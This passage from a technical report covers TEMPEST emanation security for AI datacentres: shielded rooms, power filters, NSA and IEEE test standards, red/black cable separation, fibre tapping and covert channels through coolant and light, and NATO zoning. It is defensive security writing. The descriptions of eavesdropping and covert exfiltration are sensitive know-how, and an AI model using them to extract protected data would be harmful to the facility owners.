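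The standard design still includes plastic pipe. A metal pipe fixed to the shield can pick up small voltages that imperfect joints leave on the shield's outer surface and carry them out of the building. NAVFAC therefore requires six inches of insulating pipe within two inches of the outside of the shield for TEMPEST rooms, with a metal section welded or brazed through the wall.

The whole enclosure has to be electrically isolated from the building for the same reason, except at one point. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually cited as 94-106, specifies a single connection between the shield and the building's structure, with a resistance of 1 ohm or less. When testers remove that connection, they must measure at least 10 megohms between the shield and the structure. One forgotten bracket or wet floor panel could make the enclosure fail this test.

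### Power filters and cable entries

A waveguide cannot protect an opening that contains a wire, because the wire carries signals through the shield and acts as an antenna on both sides. NAVFAC requires a filter on every electrical conductor that crosses the shield, including the neutral power line and the wires for telephones, alarms and controls.

A power filter contains inductors, which resist rapid changes in current, and capacitors, which divert rapid changes in voltage to the metal case. Mains current at 50 or 60 Hz passes through, while higher-frequency signals lose most of their strength. The NSA requires the filter to weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by at least 100 dB. The filter must also run at full load for ten hours without its case getting more than 25°C hotter than the room, and reduce the voltage by no more than 2%.

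Manufacturers often promise slightly less than this. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023), written by a director of the filter manufacturer MPE, gives the industry benchmark for mains filters as 100 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. A product that meets that benchmark may still fail NSA's requirement between 1 and 10 kHz.

A filter that passes its factory test may perform worse in a building. The usual test method, MIL-STD-220A, connects the filter to a source and a load of 50 ohms each, but real power lines have a much lower impedance at the lower frequencies, and the load varies with the equipment. Heavy current can saturate the inductor cores and weaken the filter at low frequencies. Capacitors can resonate between a few hundred kilohertz and a few megahertz, causing a sharp dip in performance that a test at only a few frequencies may miss. When Navy engineers began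 to measure filters in place, some gave 20 to 30 dB less than the required 100 dB between 14 kilohertz and several megahertz, which lets through 100 to 1,000 times as much power as the requirement allows. The measuring method was still in development, so these early results are a warning but not a general estimate of how installed filters perform.

No power filter can block the frequencies of the power supply. MIRI says a filter must pass frequencies up to at least about ten times the mains frequency, and reports that commercial TEMPEST filters leave several kilohertz unfiltered. When signal and noise are equally strong, a 10-kilohertz band can carry at most 10,000 bits per second per cable, a rate that only a hidden transmitter could approach. Slow changes in power draw, such as those at the start and end of a large computing job, also pass through the filter.

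Filters are also unsuitable for fast data cables, because the wanted signal occupies the same high frequencies as the unwanted one. In Compliance suggests optical fibre, which can enter through a narrow metal tube and needs no filter.

### The US specifications

The first widely used US test standard, MIL-STD-285, dates from 1956. According to Krieger, it requires 70 dB of attenuation against magnetic fields at 150 to 200 kHz, and 100 dB against electric fields and radio waves up to 400 MHz. In 1964, NSA's own specification, 65-6, extended the 100 dB requirement to 10 GHz. A 1972 specification, 73-2A, set lower targets for rooms lined with foil. NSA replaced 65-6 with 94-106 in October 1994.

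NSA specified the required attenuation in a graph, and Krieger lists the values. These values match the points NAVFAC gives for the 1964 specification, which suggests that NSA barely changed the main targets in 30 years.

| Frequency | 94-106: magnetic field | 94-106: electric field or radio wave | 73-2A (foil): magnetic field | 73-2A (foil): electric field or radio wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 20 dB | 70 dB | 10 dB | none set |
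| 10 kHz | 56 dB | 100 dB | 20 dB | 50 dB |
| 100 kHz | 90 dB | 100 dB | 30 dB | 50 dB |
| 1 MHz | 100 dB | 100 dB | 40 dB | 50 dB |
| 10 MHz | none set | 100 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB |
| 100 MHz to 1 GHz | none set | 100 dB | none set | 50 dB |
| 10 GHz | none set | 100 dB | none set | none set |

The magnetic figures at the top of the table are low because steel absorbs less at low frequencies. NSA asked for only 20 dB at 1 kilohertz, about what 1 millimetre of steel absorbs at that frequency.

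A room built to survive the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion uses much the same construction, and the U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and TEMPEST Protection for Facilities* (1990) covers both. But the pulse standard in Krieger's list, MIL-STD-188-125-1, requires only 80 dB of shielding, and only up to 1 GHz, so a room that meets it may leak too much for NSA.

### How testers measure a room

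The basic test measures the signal between a transmitter and a receiver a fixed distance apart, first without the shield and then with the shield between them. The difference in decibels is the shielding effectiveness at that frequency and that spot.

A shielded room's test result can depend on where the tester measures. MIL-STD-285 does not explicitly require a test around the edge of a door, and Krieger notes that testers typically measured only at the centre, where a steel door shields best. At low frequencies, IEEE 299, a method from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires measurements around the door's perimeter. Its 1997 edition covers 9 kilohertz to 18 GHz. IEEE 299 leaves the owner to set the required attenuation, so a supplier's statement that a room was "tested to IEEE 299" does not show how well the room performed.

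NSA's 94-106 sets stricter tests. For the magnetic and electric tests, the antennas face each other through the wall, 61 centimetres apart plus the wall's thickness. For radio waves, the transmitter stands at least 6 metres from the wall where practical, and the receiver may be as close as 5 centimetres. Testers measure around the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach, and at least once for every 180 square feet (17 square metres) of surface. If possible, they put the transmitter inside and the receiver outside, so the signal travels in the same direction as a real leak. The lowest reading is taken as the result for the whole enclosure.

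### Rooms that fall short of the specification

A shielding material can pass a laboratory test even if the finished room would fail. Manufacturers test foil on small samples with no seams, sometimes only about three inches across. In Compliance magazine describes a widely used foil whose data sheet shows more than 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and about 1.5 GHz. Builders put this foil between two layers of wallboard and drive screws through it.

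This construction comes from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for a SCIF, a room or building accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. The rules do not specify a level of radio shielding and do not normally require shielding on the floor or ceiling. They often rely on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, as In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains. Buyers still sometimes specify an ICD 705 wall and NSA 94-106 shielding performance in the same contract.

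In Compliance compared measurements from two finished shielded rooms. One followed 94-106. The other had an ICD 705 foil wall with added shielded doors, power filters, and waveguides for air and plumbing. The second room performed at least 55 dB worse on average, and up to 80 dB worse at some points. The foil wall was not the only cause of the difference, because the second room also had windows, which limit shielding, and its owner had asked for only 10 to 30 dB. Still, the result shows that good doors and filters help little when the rest of the shield leaks. Plumbers and electricians can add hundreds of holes to a shielded ceiling when they hang pipes and cable trays from it.

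### Wear, upkeep and retesting

Shielding starts to degrade as soon as it is built. In a bolted room, plywood swells in damp air, the bolts crush its fibres, and the joint loosens when the wood dries. Oxide also forms between the metal surfaces and blocks current. NAVFAC cites a 1981 Army study in which bolted rooms lost 15 to 20 dB in three years, even in ideal laboratory conditions. NAVFAC adds that in harsher conditions a loss of 40 dB within a year would not be unusual, especially at doors.

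These figures are hard to reconcile with NSA's requirement that a room keep its full attenuation for five years without anyone retightening the bolts. At the rate the Army measured, a bolted room would need a margin of at least 20 dB when it opened. Krieger's initial values suggest that welded rooms have this margin but bolted rooms may not. NAVFAC preferred welding for TEMPEST rooms for this reason. The US government still maintains NAVFAC's guide specification for welded rooms, *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), which includes a final test in service.

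The doors need the most upkeep. Knife-edge doors need attention about once a month, when staff clean the contact surfaces, replace any broken springs and adjust the hinges to keep the pressure even. Power filters need less care, but their capacitors can fail, and builders often install the filters where they are hard to reach. Currie expects MPE's capacitors to last as long as the building, but gives no test results to support this.

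NSA's 1994 document prescribes acceptance tests and a five-year warranty but sets no timetable for later tests, so the owner has to arrange any later tests. Krieger advises testing an existing room before installing anything new, because any alteration can ruin the shielding, and testing a new room before the interior finishes go in, while workers can still reach the seams. Replacing a door later may mean demolishing part of a wall or a raised floor to expose the joint between frame and shield.

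### From the room to the rack

An owner can also shield individual racks. Each enclosure is smaller than a shielded room, and staff can work in the hall without passing through a shielded door. But each rack needs its own filters, openings for cooling and cables, and a door seal that has to be maintained.

Modern AI racks need a lot of filter capacity. A rack that draws 200 kilowatts from a three-phase supply at 415 volts takes about 280 amperes on each phase. NAVFAC advised keeping each filter to 100 amperes where possible, because most manufacturers could not test larger ones under load. Under that advice, the rack would need three filters on each phase, plus filters for the neutral. MPE now sells filters of up to 4,800 amperes for whole buildings, and a three-phase set of that size could supply about 17 such racks. Fanless racks don't need large air vents, but the water problem then applies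 to every coolant pipe. MIRI expects the cooling, power and optical links of AI racks to make NSA's attenuation figures difficult to reach.

Racks are also hard to test. NSA's magnetic test places an antenna about 30 centimetres from each side of the wall, and a rack full of equipment has no room for the inner one. Between 20 and 300 MHz, the 1997 edition of IEEE 299 applies only to enclosures at least 2 metres across, and a standard rack is about 60 centimetres wide. The buyer and manufacturer therefore have to agree on a different test before either can claim a shielding figure for the finished rack.

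## 1970s to 2010s: separating cables and replacing copper with fibre

A shielded room still needs wires that lead outside. Red/black separation keeps sensitive signals off those wires, so filters have less to remove. A red wire, which carries readable sensitive data, may lead only to other red equipment or to an encryption device, whose output is black. Red and black lines must also be far enough apart that the black line doesn't pick up the red signal and carry it out of the building, as happened on the line the CIA tested in 1951.

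The US military issued its first handbook on the subject in 1972. The revised edition, MIL-HDBK-232A, is the Department of Defense's *Red/Black Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (1987). NSTISSC, a government committee on the security of sensitive communications, wrote *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), or NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95, to replace a classified document from 1982. The 1995 guidance became public through a freedom of information request. Its successor, CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13, dates from January 2014.

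### How a red signal gets into a black line

Two neighbouring wires act as a weak capacitor. When the voltage on the red wire changes, its electric field pushes a small current into the black wire. The current grows with the voltage, the frequency and the length of the parallel run, and shrinks with the distance between the wires.

A changing current in the red wire also creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the black circuit:

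V = 2π × f × M × I

Here V is the induced voltage, f is the frequency, I is the current in the red wire, and M is the mutual inductance, which measures how strongly the two circuits are linked. For two parallel wires whose return currents flow in a metal surface beneath them,

M = 10⁻⁷ × L × ln(1 + (2h / d)²)

L is the length of the parallel run, h is the height of the wires above the metal surface, and d is the distance between the wires, all in metres. Doubling the length, frequency or current doubles the voltage. When d is much larger than h, doubling d cuts the voltage to about a quarter. The formula holds for runs up to about a tenth of a wavelength, which is 30 metres at 1 MHz.

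Twisting each signal wire with its return wire weakens the magnetic field, because the two currents flow in opposite directions and their fields largely cancel. A metal shield around the cable blocks the electric field, and currents in the shield oppose the magnetic one. NSTISSC recommended a braid that covers 85 to 90% of the cable and makes contact all the way round at both ends. Installers often connect the shield through a short twisted tail of wire instead, called a pigtail. A 10-centimetre pigtail has an inductance of roughly 100 nanohenries, which at 100 MHz adds an impedance of about 63 ohms to a path where current should flow freely to ground. NSTISSC warned that a long pigtail can completely cancel the benefit of the shield at some frequencies.

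The red and black circuits may also share a ground wire. Every wire has some impedance, so a red current returning through the shared wire creates a voltage that adds to the black circuit's signal. The Department of Defense found this problem in RS-232C, a common standard for connecting computers to other devices. All the signals in an RS-232C cable share one return wire, and some equipment connects this wire to the electrical safety ground, which runs through the whole building. Red data can then reach the black area through the safety wiring, however far apart the data cables are. The remedy is to disconnect the return wire from the safety ground, give each signal its own return wire and run a separate connection to the signal ground.

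### The published distances

The two documents agree on the spacing of cables but not of equipment.

| Separation between | Department of Defense, 1987 | NSTISSC, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Red and black cables | 5 cm, or 2.5 cm where they cross at right angles | 5 cm |
| Red and black cables running parallel for more than 30 m | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Red and black equipment with strong suppression of emissions | 5 cm | 50 cm |
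| Red and black equipment without it | 1.8 m | 1 m |

The smaller cable distance at right-angle crossings makes sense because perpendicular wires have almost no magnetic coupling. The Department of Defense's equipment distances also depended on signal voltage. The department treated connections below 6 volts as low risk, but RS-232C allows up to 15 volts, so ordinary commercial equipment usually needed the larger distance.

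NSTISSC relaxed its equipment distances where the owner controlled more than 100 metres of land around the site. Red equipment then had to be kept away only from black wires that left the controlled area or led to a radio transmitter, and from power lines that fed a transmitter. A transmitter can broadcast whatever the wires connected to it pick up. NSTISSC also wanted all but the best-suppressed red equipment to be at least 3 metres from any transmitter.

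All these distances are recommendations, and a government TEMPEST specialist decides which of them a site needs. If a site can't meet one of them, the specialist may order measurements, filters or other steps. NSTISSC gives no calculation for the 5-centimetre figure.

Metal conduit can replace distance between cables. A Defense Department checklist for security inspectors, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, cites the 2014 guidance and keeps the distances of 5 and 15 centimetres, but waives them if metal conduit or an enclosed metal tray separates the lines. The checklist's December 2025 edition still contains this rule. The waiver is reasonable for steel, since a 1-millimetre wall absorbs far more than 100 dB at 100 kilohertz. Any remaining leak will come mainly from the joints and ends. But the conduit has to separate red from black, because two copper cables inside the same conduit have no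 metal between them. Both older documents advise against sharing a conduit in this way.

Separating the cables also does not stop a technician from plugging a red cable into a black socket. The Department of Defense therefore wanted the red and black patch panels, where staff reroute connections by hand, to be further apart than the longest available patch cord, traditionally 6 feet (1.8 metres). In a smaller room, the panels could use plugs that did not fit each other. Designers could also wire the two panels differently, so that a wrong connection stopped the encryption device from working.

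### A worked cable room

A small room might hold a red rack, a cabinet for the encryption device and a black rack in a row, each 60 centimetres wide. If none of the equipment has TEMPEST suppression, then under the 1987 rules the encryption cabinet stands 0.9 metres from the rack on either side, and each rack stands 0.9 metres from the nearest wall so that inspectors can look behind it. The room therefore has to be 5.4 metres long. With suppressed, low-voltage equipment, the gaps on either side of the encryption cabinet shrink to 5 centimetres each and the length falls to 3.7 metres. The red and black racks are then 70 centimetres apart, which also satisfies NSTISSC's 50-centimetre rule.

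Red and black cables leave the room in open trays and run side by side along a 40-metre corridor. Because the run is longer than 30 metres, the trays must be 15 centimetres apart. If each tray is 30 centimetres wide, the two trays and the gap take up 75 centimetres of the corridor's width.

Suppose the nearest red and black wires are both unshielded and lie 5 centimetres above a shared metal surface, and the red wire carries a 1 milliamp signal at 100 kilohertz. If the wires are 5 centimetres apart, the formula gives an induced voltage of about 4 millivolts in the black wire. At 15 centimetres apart, it gives about 0.9 millivolts, which is 13 dB less.

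That is still a strong signal, about 70 dB above the unavoidable thermal noise of about 0.3 microvolts in a 50-ohm receiver with a bandwidth of 100 kilohertz. A real line picks up other noise too, but 15 centimetres is clearly poor protection for bare wires. The spacing rules only make sense together with twisted pairs, shielded cable and weak signals, and the Department of Defense did assume low-voltage signals, each with its own return wire.

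The 30-metre threshold is also crude. Two of these bare wires can run 5 centimetres apart for 29 metres and still comply, but the black wire then picks up about three times as much as it would over 40 metres at 15 centimetres. A designer with room to spare should therefore use the wider spacing on shorter runs too.

### Power, grounding and stray conductors

Signals from red equipment can leak onto the power supply, and other equipment on the same supply can then carry them out on its own cables. The Department of Defense separated the supply for computers and communications from the one for lighting and air conditioning. If the red equipment lacked adequate filters of its own, designers had to divide the computer supply again into red power and black power, with separate panels and conduits.

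A motor-generator can isolate red power without a conventional filter. Mains electricity drives a motor, which turns a generator through a shaft with an insulating section, so no conductor links the two. An uninterruptible power supply can also give some isolation, because it converts the mains to direct current and back. Many of these units connect the load straight to the mains if they fail, and the Department of Defense forbade this bypass on units that fed red equipment.

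One of NSTISSC's power rules suits AI halls poorly. It required no filter if the site's transformer stood inside the controlled area and supplied an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A single modern AI rack draws twice that, so almost any AI facility with its own transformer would be exempt. NSTISSC did not explain the threshold, but it may have assumed that the signals of many separate machines mix together on a large supply. That reasoning applies much less to an AI cluster, where thousands of chips may start and stop work at the same time on the same job.

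An electrical safety ground makes a poor reference for red signals because it leads back to the building's power distribution. The Department of Defense instead recommended a copper sheet or grid under or above all the equipment, with short connections to each rack. NSTISSC limited each connection to a twentieth of the wavelength at the highest frequency of interest. That limit is 15 centimetres at 100 MHz but only 1.5 centimetres at 1 GHz, which is too short to be practical for a whole rack.

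Pipes, air ducts, sprinkler lines and alarm wires are stray conductors too. Designers usually fit pipes and ducts with a non-conductive section at the edge of the controlled area, as they do at the wall of a shielded room. Fire and electrical codes sometimes forbid this, for example in a sprinkler system, so the designer has to move the equipment or ground the pipe instead. The Department of Defense also told installers to account for every conductor that entered the building and to ground the spare ones.

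A plastic section interrupts the metal of a cooling pipe but not the water inside it, which may also carry a signal. MIRI estimates that a hidden transmitter could send hundreds of kilobits per second or more by varying the voltage in a column of cooling water, even if the water is very pure. It suggests grounding both the pipes and the coolant to the wall of the enclosure. The estimate is theoretical and covers only deliberate transmission. It does not show that an eavesdropper could recover the ordinary emissions of AI chips from the coolant, but it is a reason for owners to test the coolant as well as the pipes.

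### Why fibre solves the coupling problem

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light in a strand of glass. The core of the strand slows light slightly more than the layer around it, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core. Because glass does not conduct electricity, the pulses create no current that could emit radio waves, and a nearby electric or magnetic field cannot induce a current in the fibre.

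NSTISSC therefore allowed red and black fibres, unlike red and black copper cables, to share a tray or conduit under certain conditions. The fibres could not share a multi-fibre cable, because a technician could connect the wrong strand. A black fibre in a red conduit needed an opaque, non-conductive sheath and could contain no metal. A red fibre in a black conduit had to meet the same conditions and leave the conduit before it exited the controlled area.

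Fibre can also carry fast data through a shield, a task for which filters are unsuitable. In an optical isolator, a light source on one side of the shield sends the data through a fibre in a narrow metal tube to a detector on the other side. NSTISSC said these devices provided more than 120 dB of isolation at frequencies from direct current to 10 GHz.

### What fibre leaves exposed

The data starts and ends as an electrical signal, so the converters at both ends of a fibre can radiate like any other red circuit. They need the same separation and shielding as the computers they connect.

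Some fibre cables contain a steel wire for strength or a metal sheath to prevent damage. This metal can pick up signals from nearby red equipment and carry them along the cable, even though the glass does not. NSTISSC told installers to treat a red fibre cable with metal parts as if it were copper. All-plastic cables avoid this problem.

A spy who can reach the fibre can tap it. When a fibre bends sharply, some of the light hits the boundary of the core too steeply to reflect and escapes through the side, where a clip-on detector can collect it without cutting the glass. Diverting 1% of the light weakens the signal by 0.04 dB, which the owner may not notice among the link's normal fluctuations. A larger tap is easier to detect by monitoring the light's power. Encryption protects against taps of any size because the spy collects only black (encrypted) data.

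Malicious hardware at one end can hide extra data in the light itself. MIRI lists additional wavelengths that a monitoring device doesn't capture, and small changes in the pulses' timing or polarisation (the direction in which the light wave vibrates). The Department of Defense had found a similar weakness in optical isolators, some of which repeated any signal within their electrical limits. It solved this by using a clock to make the isolator send fresh pulses at fixed times. The same method should remove most hidden timing signals from a modern link, and a new light source would also remove extra wavelengths and polarisation changes. But no such device can remove a message hidden in the legitimate data.

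Fibre is also sensitive to vibration. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser pulses down a fibre and measures the light that scatters back, which changes wherever sound or movement stretches the glass. MIRI cites a commercial instrument that records vibrations at up to 50 kilohertz, and says the technique works over kilometres. It infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB from an experiment with a sound source in the air 2 metres from the fibre. A spy with access to the far end of a fibre might use it as a microphone, although the noise of an AI hall would make this difficult. Grounding has no effect on a spare fibre, so the owner has to remove the fibre or control both ends.

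### Protected distribution systems

Red lines sometimes have to cross an area that people without clearance can enter, such as a shared corridor or the ground between two buildings. If the owner doesn't encrypt the data, the line needs a protected distribution system, which is cabling with enough physical protection to carry readable classified information. A copper system also has to contain electromagnetic radiation, while a fibre system is mainly meant to prevent tapping.

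CNSSI 7003, a 2015 instruction, contains the US rules for these systems. A hardened system encloses the cable in steel conduit or ducting with permanently sealed joints, and staff regularly inspect it for damage. An alarmed system uses sensors to detect tampering. The sensor can be an optical fibre, since vibration or bending alters the light passing through it. Continuous observation can replace an alarm where guards can see the whole route at all times.

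Tapping is still possible despite these measures. NSTISSC described a hardened path as one that delays an intruder, and delay helps only if someone responds in time or discovers the damage soon afterwards. Over long distances, encryption is often easier because it makes the line black, so every metre no longer needs guarding.

Encryption was not always available. The Department of Defense noted in 1987 that all the computers on some local networks shared one cable, and that no existing technique could keep two users' traffic private from the rest. If such a network carried classified data, the whole network was red. Every user had to work at the same security level, and the cable had to run in a protected distribution system wherever it crossed an uncontrolled area. The department advised keeping these networks small and not connecting them to others.

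An AI cluster has a similar problem if its chips exchange readable data over a common network. Unless the owner encrypts each link, the whole network, including every switch, is red. Modern equipment can encrypt links between buildings much more easily than the computers of 1987 could, so protected conduit now makes most sense for short links that encryption would slow too much.

### Red and black inside an AI rack

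Red/black rules assume that a designer can move cables apart, which is largely impossible inside an AI rack. The chips need unencrypted weights for their calculations, so nearly all the copper connecting the chips is red. According to NVIDIA, a Vera Rubin rack contains 5,000 cables with a total length of just over two miles, an average of about 65 centimetres each. Replacing these cables with fibre would remove the copper but add thousands of converters, which would also radiate.

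Fast links between AI chips use frequencies in the tens of gigahertz, so even the short cables are long relative to the wavelengths they carry. At 20 GHz the wavelength is 1.5 centimetres, so the average cable is more than 40 wavelengths long and can radiate well if its shield is faulty. NSA's attenuation requirement for shielded rooms stops at 10 GHz, and its typical quarter-inch honeycomb vent stops blocking signals at about 24 GHz. A room could therefore pass the NSA test and still leak at frequencies that the links use. Good cable shields and paired wires reduce this radiation, and a listener would have to separate one link from thousands of similar ones. The highest frequencies are therefore probably a less promising target than slower patterns, such as changes in memory activity.

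It is more practical to treat the whole rack as red and concentrate on what leaves it. Besides power and cooling, this includes the network administrators use to restart servers, and the wires from temperature sensors and leak detectors. These lines may carry nothing sensitive and count as black, but they begin a few centimetres from red processors. The Defense Department's checklist, in its 2025 edition as in earlier ones, specifies 1 metre between red processors and black equipment, which is impossible inside a server. An owner can convert such lines to metal-free fibre at the edge of the rack, filtering or isolating the converter's power supply so that signals don't leak through it.

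Black equipment should also stand in a separate row if space allows. With racks 60 centimetres wide, a 1-metre gap takes up two rack positions, while a 50-centimetre gap for well-suppressed equipment takes up one. A large rural campus may not need either gap, because NSTISSC dropped the separation distance between red and black equipment where the owner controlled more than 100 metres around the site. Copper lines that leave the campus would still need separation from the red racks.

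## 1985 to 2026: public demonstrations, cost reviews and graded protection zones

Governments kept nearly all detailed work on compromising emanations secret until 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published the first unclassified technical analysis of the risk from computer monitors. He eavesdropped on a real system from hundreds of metres away, using a television set and about $15 of extra equipment. Many security specialists had believed only governments could do this. A television worked as the receiver because a cathode-ray monitor drew its picture line by line, much as a television did, so the leaked signal resembled a broadcast.

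### From cathode-ray tubes to digital video

Flat panels also leak their contents, even though they have no electron beam, because the cable that carries the picture to the panel radiates. Kuhn demonstrated this by recovering text from a laptop 10 metres away.

The recovered picture can look quite different from the original because the listener receives the radiation from each colour's digital code, not the brightness of the colour. Two very different colours may therefore radiate almost equally, and two shades that look the same may radiate very differently. The contrast also changes with the frequency the listener tunes to, and text is readable at frequencies where the letters and their background radiate differently. Adding random noise to the last bit of each colour value may make the picture unintelligible, but this is not a secure defence.

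*Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) memo by Jaikaran and Benson (2026), lists later demonstrations. In 2013 Kuhn reconstructed the picture on flat-panel television sets, and in 2020 three other researchers used emissions from digital video cables to reveal objects on a screen. Jaikaran and Benson note that the equipment is easy to buy, but that less is known about the skill an attack requires or how well such demonstrations would work under real conditions.

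A server hall has few screens, so these findings matter more for the offices where researchers read code and results. A spy who wants a single sentence about a training method may find an office screen easier to target than a server rack.

### What blanket protection cost

The US government was already spending heavily on protection when van Eck's paper appeared. In 1984 the computer maker Zenith Data Systems won a $100 million contract to supply the military with TEMPEST computers. *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, cites an estimate that the Defense Department spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on TEMPEST. Nobody knew the exact total, because TEMPEST had no separate budget line. The Air Force estimated that protection added about 25% to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price.

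Some of this money was wasted. At four Air Force sites, TEMPEST officers required approved equipment for all classified data processing without checking whether the site needed it. An Air Force office told one contractor to build a shielded enclosure estimated to cost at least $500,000. The contractor objected, and an evaluation found that measures costing about $90,000 would be adequate. Another contractor saved about $800,000 after an evaluation showed that two planned enclosures were unnecessary.

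Other sites had too little protection, or protection that no one had checked. An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection. The service that inspected contractors told GAO that most of its staff lacked the expertise, and they often checked only whether the contractor had written a plan.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department evaluate each site before buying protection. National procedures had provided for such evaluations since January 1984, but the department had not written them into its own regulations. The department issued a new directive in 1990. In a follow-up to its audit, GAO warned that requirements could still vary between parts of the department and cause unnecessary costs.

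### Why the US relaxed its domestic rules

In 1991 the CIA's Inspector General called for a review of domestic TEMPEST requirements based on the actual threat. The results suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting against a weakness that spies were very unlikely to exploit. Many agencies then began to waive the requirements inside the United States.

The Joint Security Commission, which the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had set up to review security rules, supported the change in February 1994. *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, a chapter of its report hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes domestic TEMPEST protection as a prime example of excessive security. In one case, an aerospace company was renovating a building for two secret US programmes that both required separate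 areas and TEMPEST protection, which raised the cost from $1.5 million to $3 million. The only purpose was to stop them from detecting each other's signals.

The commission considered the domestic threat minimal because a foreign service would have to keep an expert close to the target for a long time, in surroundings it did not control. The commission knew of no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the United States, and most past losses had involved insiders. A classified study of 40 years of searches had found few hidden listening devices in the country, and the overwhelming majority of technical attacks had been overseas. In one such attack, Soviet agents hid sensors in electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow, and the sensors transmitted the text by radio as staff typed it.

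The commission therefore recommended that agencies use TEMPEST countermeasures inside the country only in response to specific threat data and with the approval of the department or agency head. It still wanted occasional spot checks and an active programme overseas.

### The listener who leaves no trace

Some agencies kept their domestic protection, arguing that it discouraged eavesdropping attempts and that better technology would make equipment more vulnerable in future.

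The commission's own report also hints at a weakness in its evidence, noting that an attacker can collect emanations without the user knowing of any loss. A burglar may leave a broken lock and a search may turn up a hidden microphone, but a receiver in a flat across the street leaves nothing inside the target. Jaikaran and Benson give this as a reason a foreign intelligence service might prefer the method in some situations.

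If the authorities detected one listening operation in twenty, the chance that ten separate operations would all go unnoticed would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. A lack of detected cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody is listening, and weaker still if the detection rate is lower.

The commission's argument that spies have easier methods is stronger, because it does not depend on anyone detecting attacks. A spy who can recruit an employee or break into a network has little reason to spend months outside a building with an antenna. Jaikaran and Benson similarly argue that ordinary cyberattacks now work so well that indirect collection is rarely necessary. But the argument applies less well to a facility that has cut its network connections and screens its staff closely, since Boak expected spies to turn to emanations once easier methods were unavailable.

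The commission was right to oppose blanket spending, but its report is a poor basis for assuming that a facility of exceptional value needs no protection.

### Equipment levels and room zones

A graded system allows options between protecting everything and protecting nothing. *NSTISSI 7000*, a US national instruction on TEMPEST countermeasures for facilities, requires a certified specialist to carry out or approve a review of certain sites. The review may show that no countermeasures are needed. If they are needed, the specialist recommends the most cost-effective measure that keeps the emanations within the control zone.

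NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, replaced three older standards in 2006 and defines three levels of protection. The emission limits are classified, but the distances they are based on are public. The US has three corresponding levels.

| NATO equipment level | US level | Assumed distance to the listener | Free-space loss compared with 1 metre | NATO room zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | About 1 metre, such as the next room | 0 dB | Zone 0 |
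| B | II | At least 20 metres | 26 dB | Zone 1 |
| C | III | At least 100 metres | 40 dB | Zone 2 |

The level describes how much a machine emits, and the zone describes how well its surroundings weaken those emissions. A Level A machine emits little enough to be used in any room, while a Level C machine is suitable only for a room in Zone 2 or better. NATO also has a Zone 3 at the top of the scale. These zones are unrelated to the Red Zones in the SL5 Standard, which are hardened areas for sensitive AI information.

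To assign a zone, testers measure how much a signal weakens between the room and the edge of the area that the owner controls. Walls count as well as distance. For a signal in the far field, a rough estimate of the total loss is

L = 20 × log10(d) + W

L is the loss in decibels compared with a distance of 1 metre in free space, d is the distance to the boundary in metres, and W is the loss through the building. Based on the distances in the table, a room needs about 26 dB for Zone 1 and 40 dB for Zone 2. A room 30 metres from the boundary gets 29.5 dB from distance. If its walls add 12 dB, the total is 41.5 dB, which is enough for Zone 2. The loss through a wall varies with frequency, so a cautious tester would use the lowest loss measured across the whole frequency range.

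The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a manual for security staff at air bases, uses a simpler method that treats zones as 16 dB apart. A poured concrete floor on a steel pan counts for about 20 dB, enough to raise the room above or below it by one zone. An 8-inch reinforced concrete wall counts for 12 dB, or three-quarters of a zone, and a brick or cinder-block wall for 4 dB, or a quarter.

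This shortcut can overstate the protection of rooms very close to the boundary, so measurement is safer where the result matters. By the free-space rule, moving the listener from 1 metre to 20 metres away weakens the signal by 26 dB, not 16 dB. If the listener is 1 metre away, 20 dB of concrete has the same effect as moving the listener to 10 metres, half the distance the next zone requires.

### A longer standoff and cheaper machines

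A table in the U.S. Air Force manual matches equipment to sites. Equipment without a better rating is grouped with Level III equipment in the least protected class. This class carries no special warning if the owner controls more than 100 metres around the equipment. Between 20 and 100 metres, it carries a warning of possible serious hazards, and a specialist has to check measurements of the equipment and the building. Level II equipment carries no such warning at that distance. The site may still need filters or cable separation in any of these cases.

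A hypothetical AI hall measures 100 by 50 metres and contains $100 million worth of servers. To keep a listener at least 100 metres away on every side, the owner needs about 6.6 hectares, including the ground under the hall. A 20-metre margin needs only about 1.2 hectares. The larger site takes 5.4 hectares (13 acres) more land, but it can use ordinary servers, while the smaller site would need Level II servers.

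If protection added 25% to the price of the servers, as the Air Force estimated in 1986, it would cost an extra $25 million. The additional land would have to cost almost $1.9 million an acre before protected servers became the cheaper choice, or about $7.5 million an acre if protection doubled the price of the servers. Both price estimates come from 1980s computers, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of protecting AI racks. The owner could also use the land for several generations of servers, but would have to pay for protection again with each generation. Certification also has to cover the complete system, since a single unshielded cable can change how the whole system radiates.

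The 100-metre figure is safe only if the servers belong in the class that the table assumes, which covers machines whose emanations need between 20 and 100 metres of space. The manual also lists a Zone D for equipment that needs more than 100 metres. The manual's generic ratings are averages for similar machines, and it is much older than today's AI racks. An owner should measure the emissions of a full rack under load before relying on 100 metres.

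### What fails when the owner loses the land

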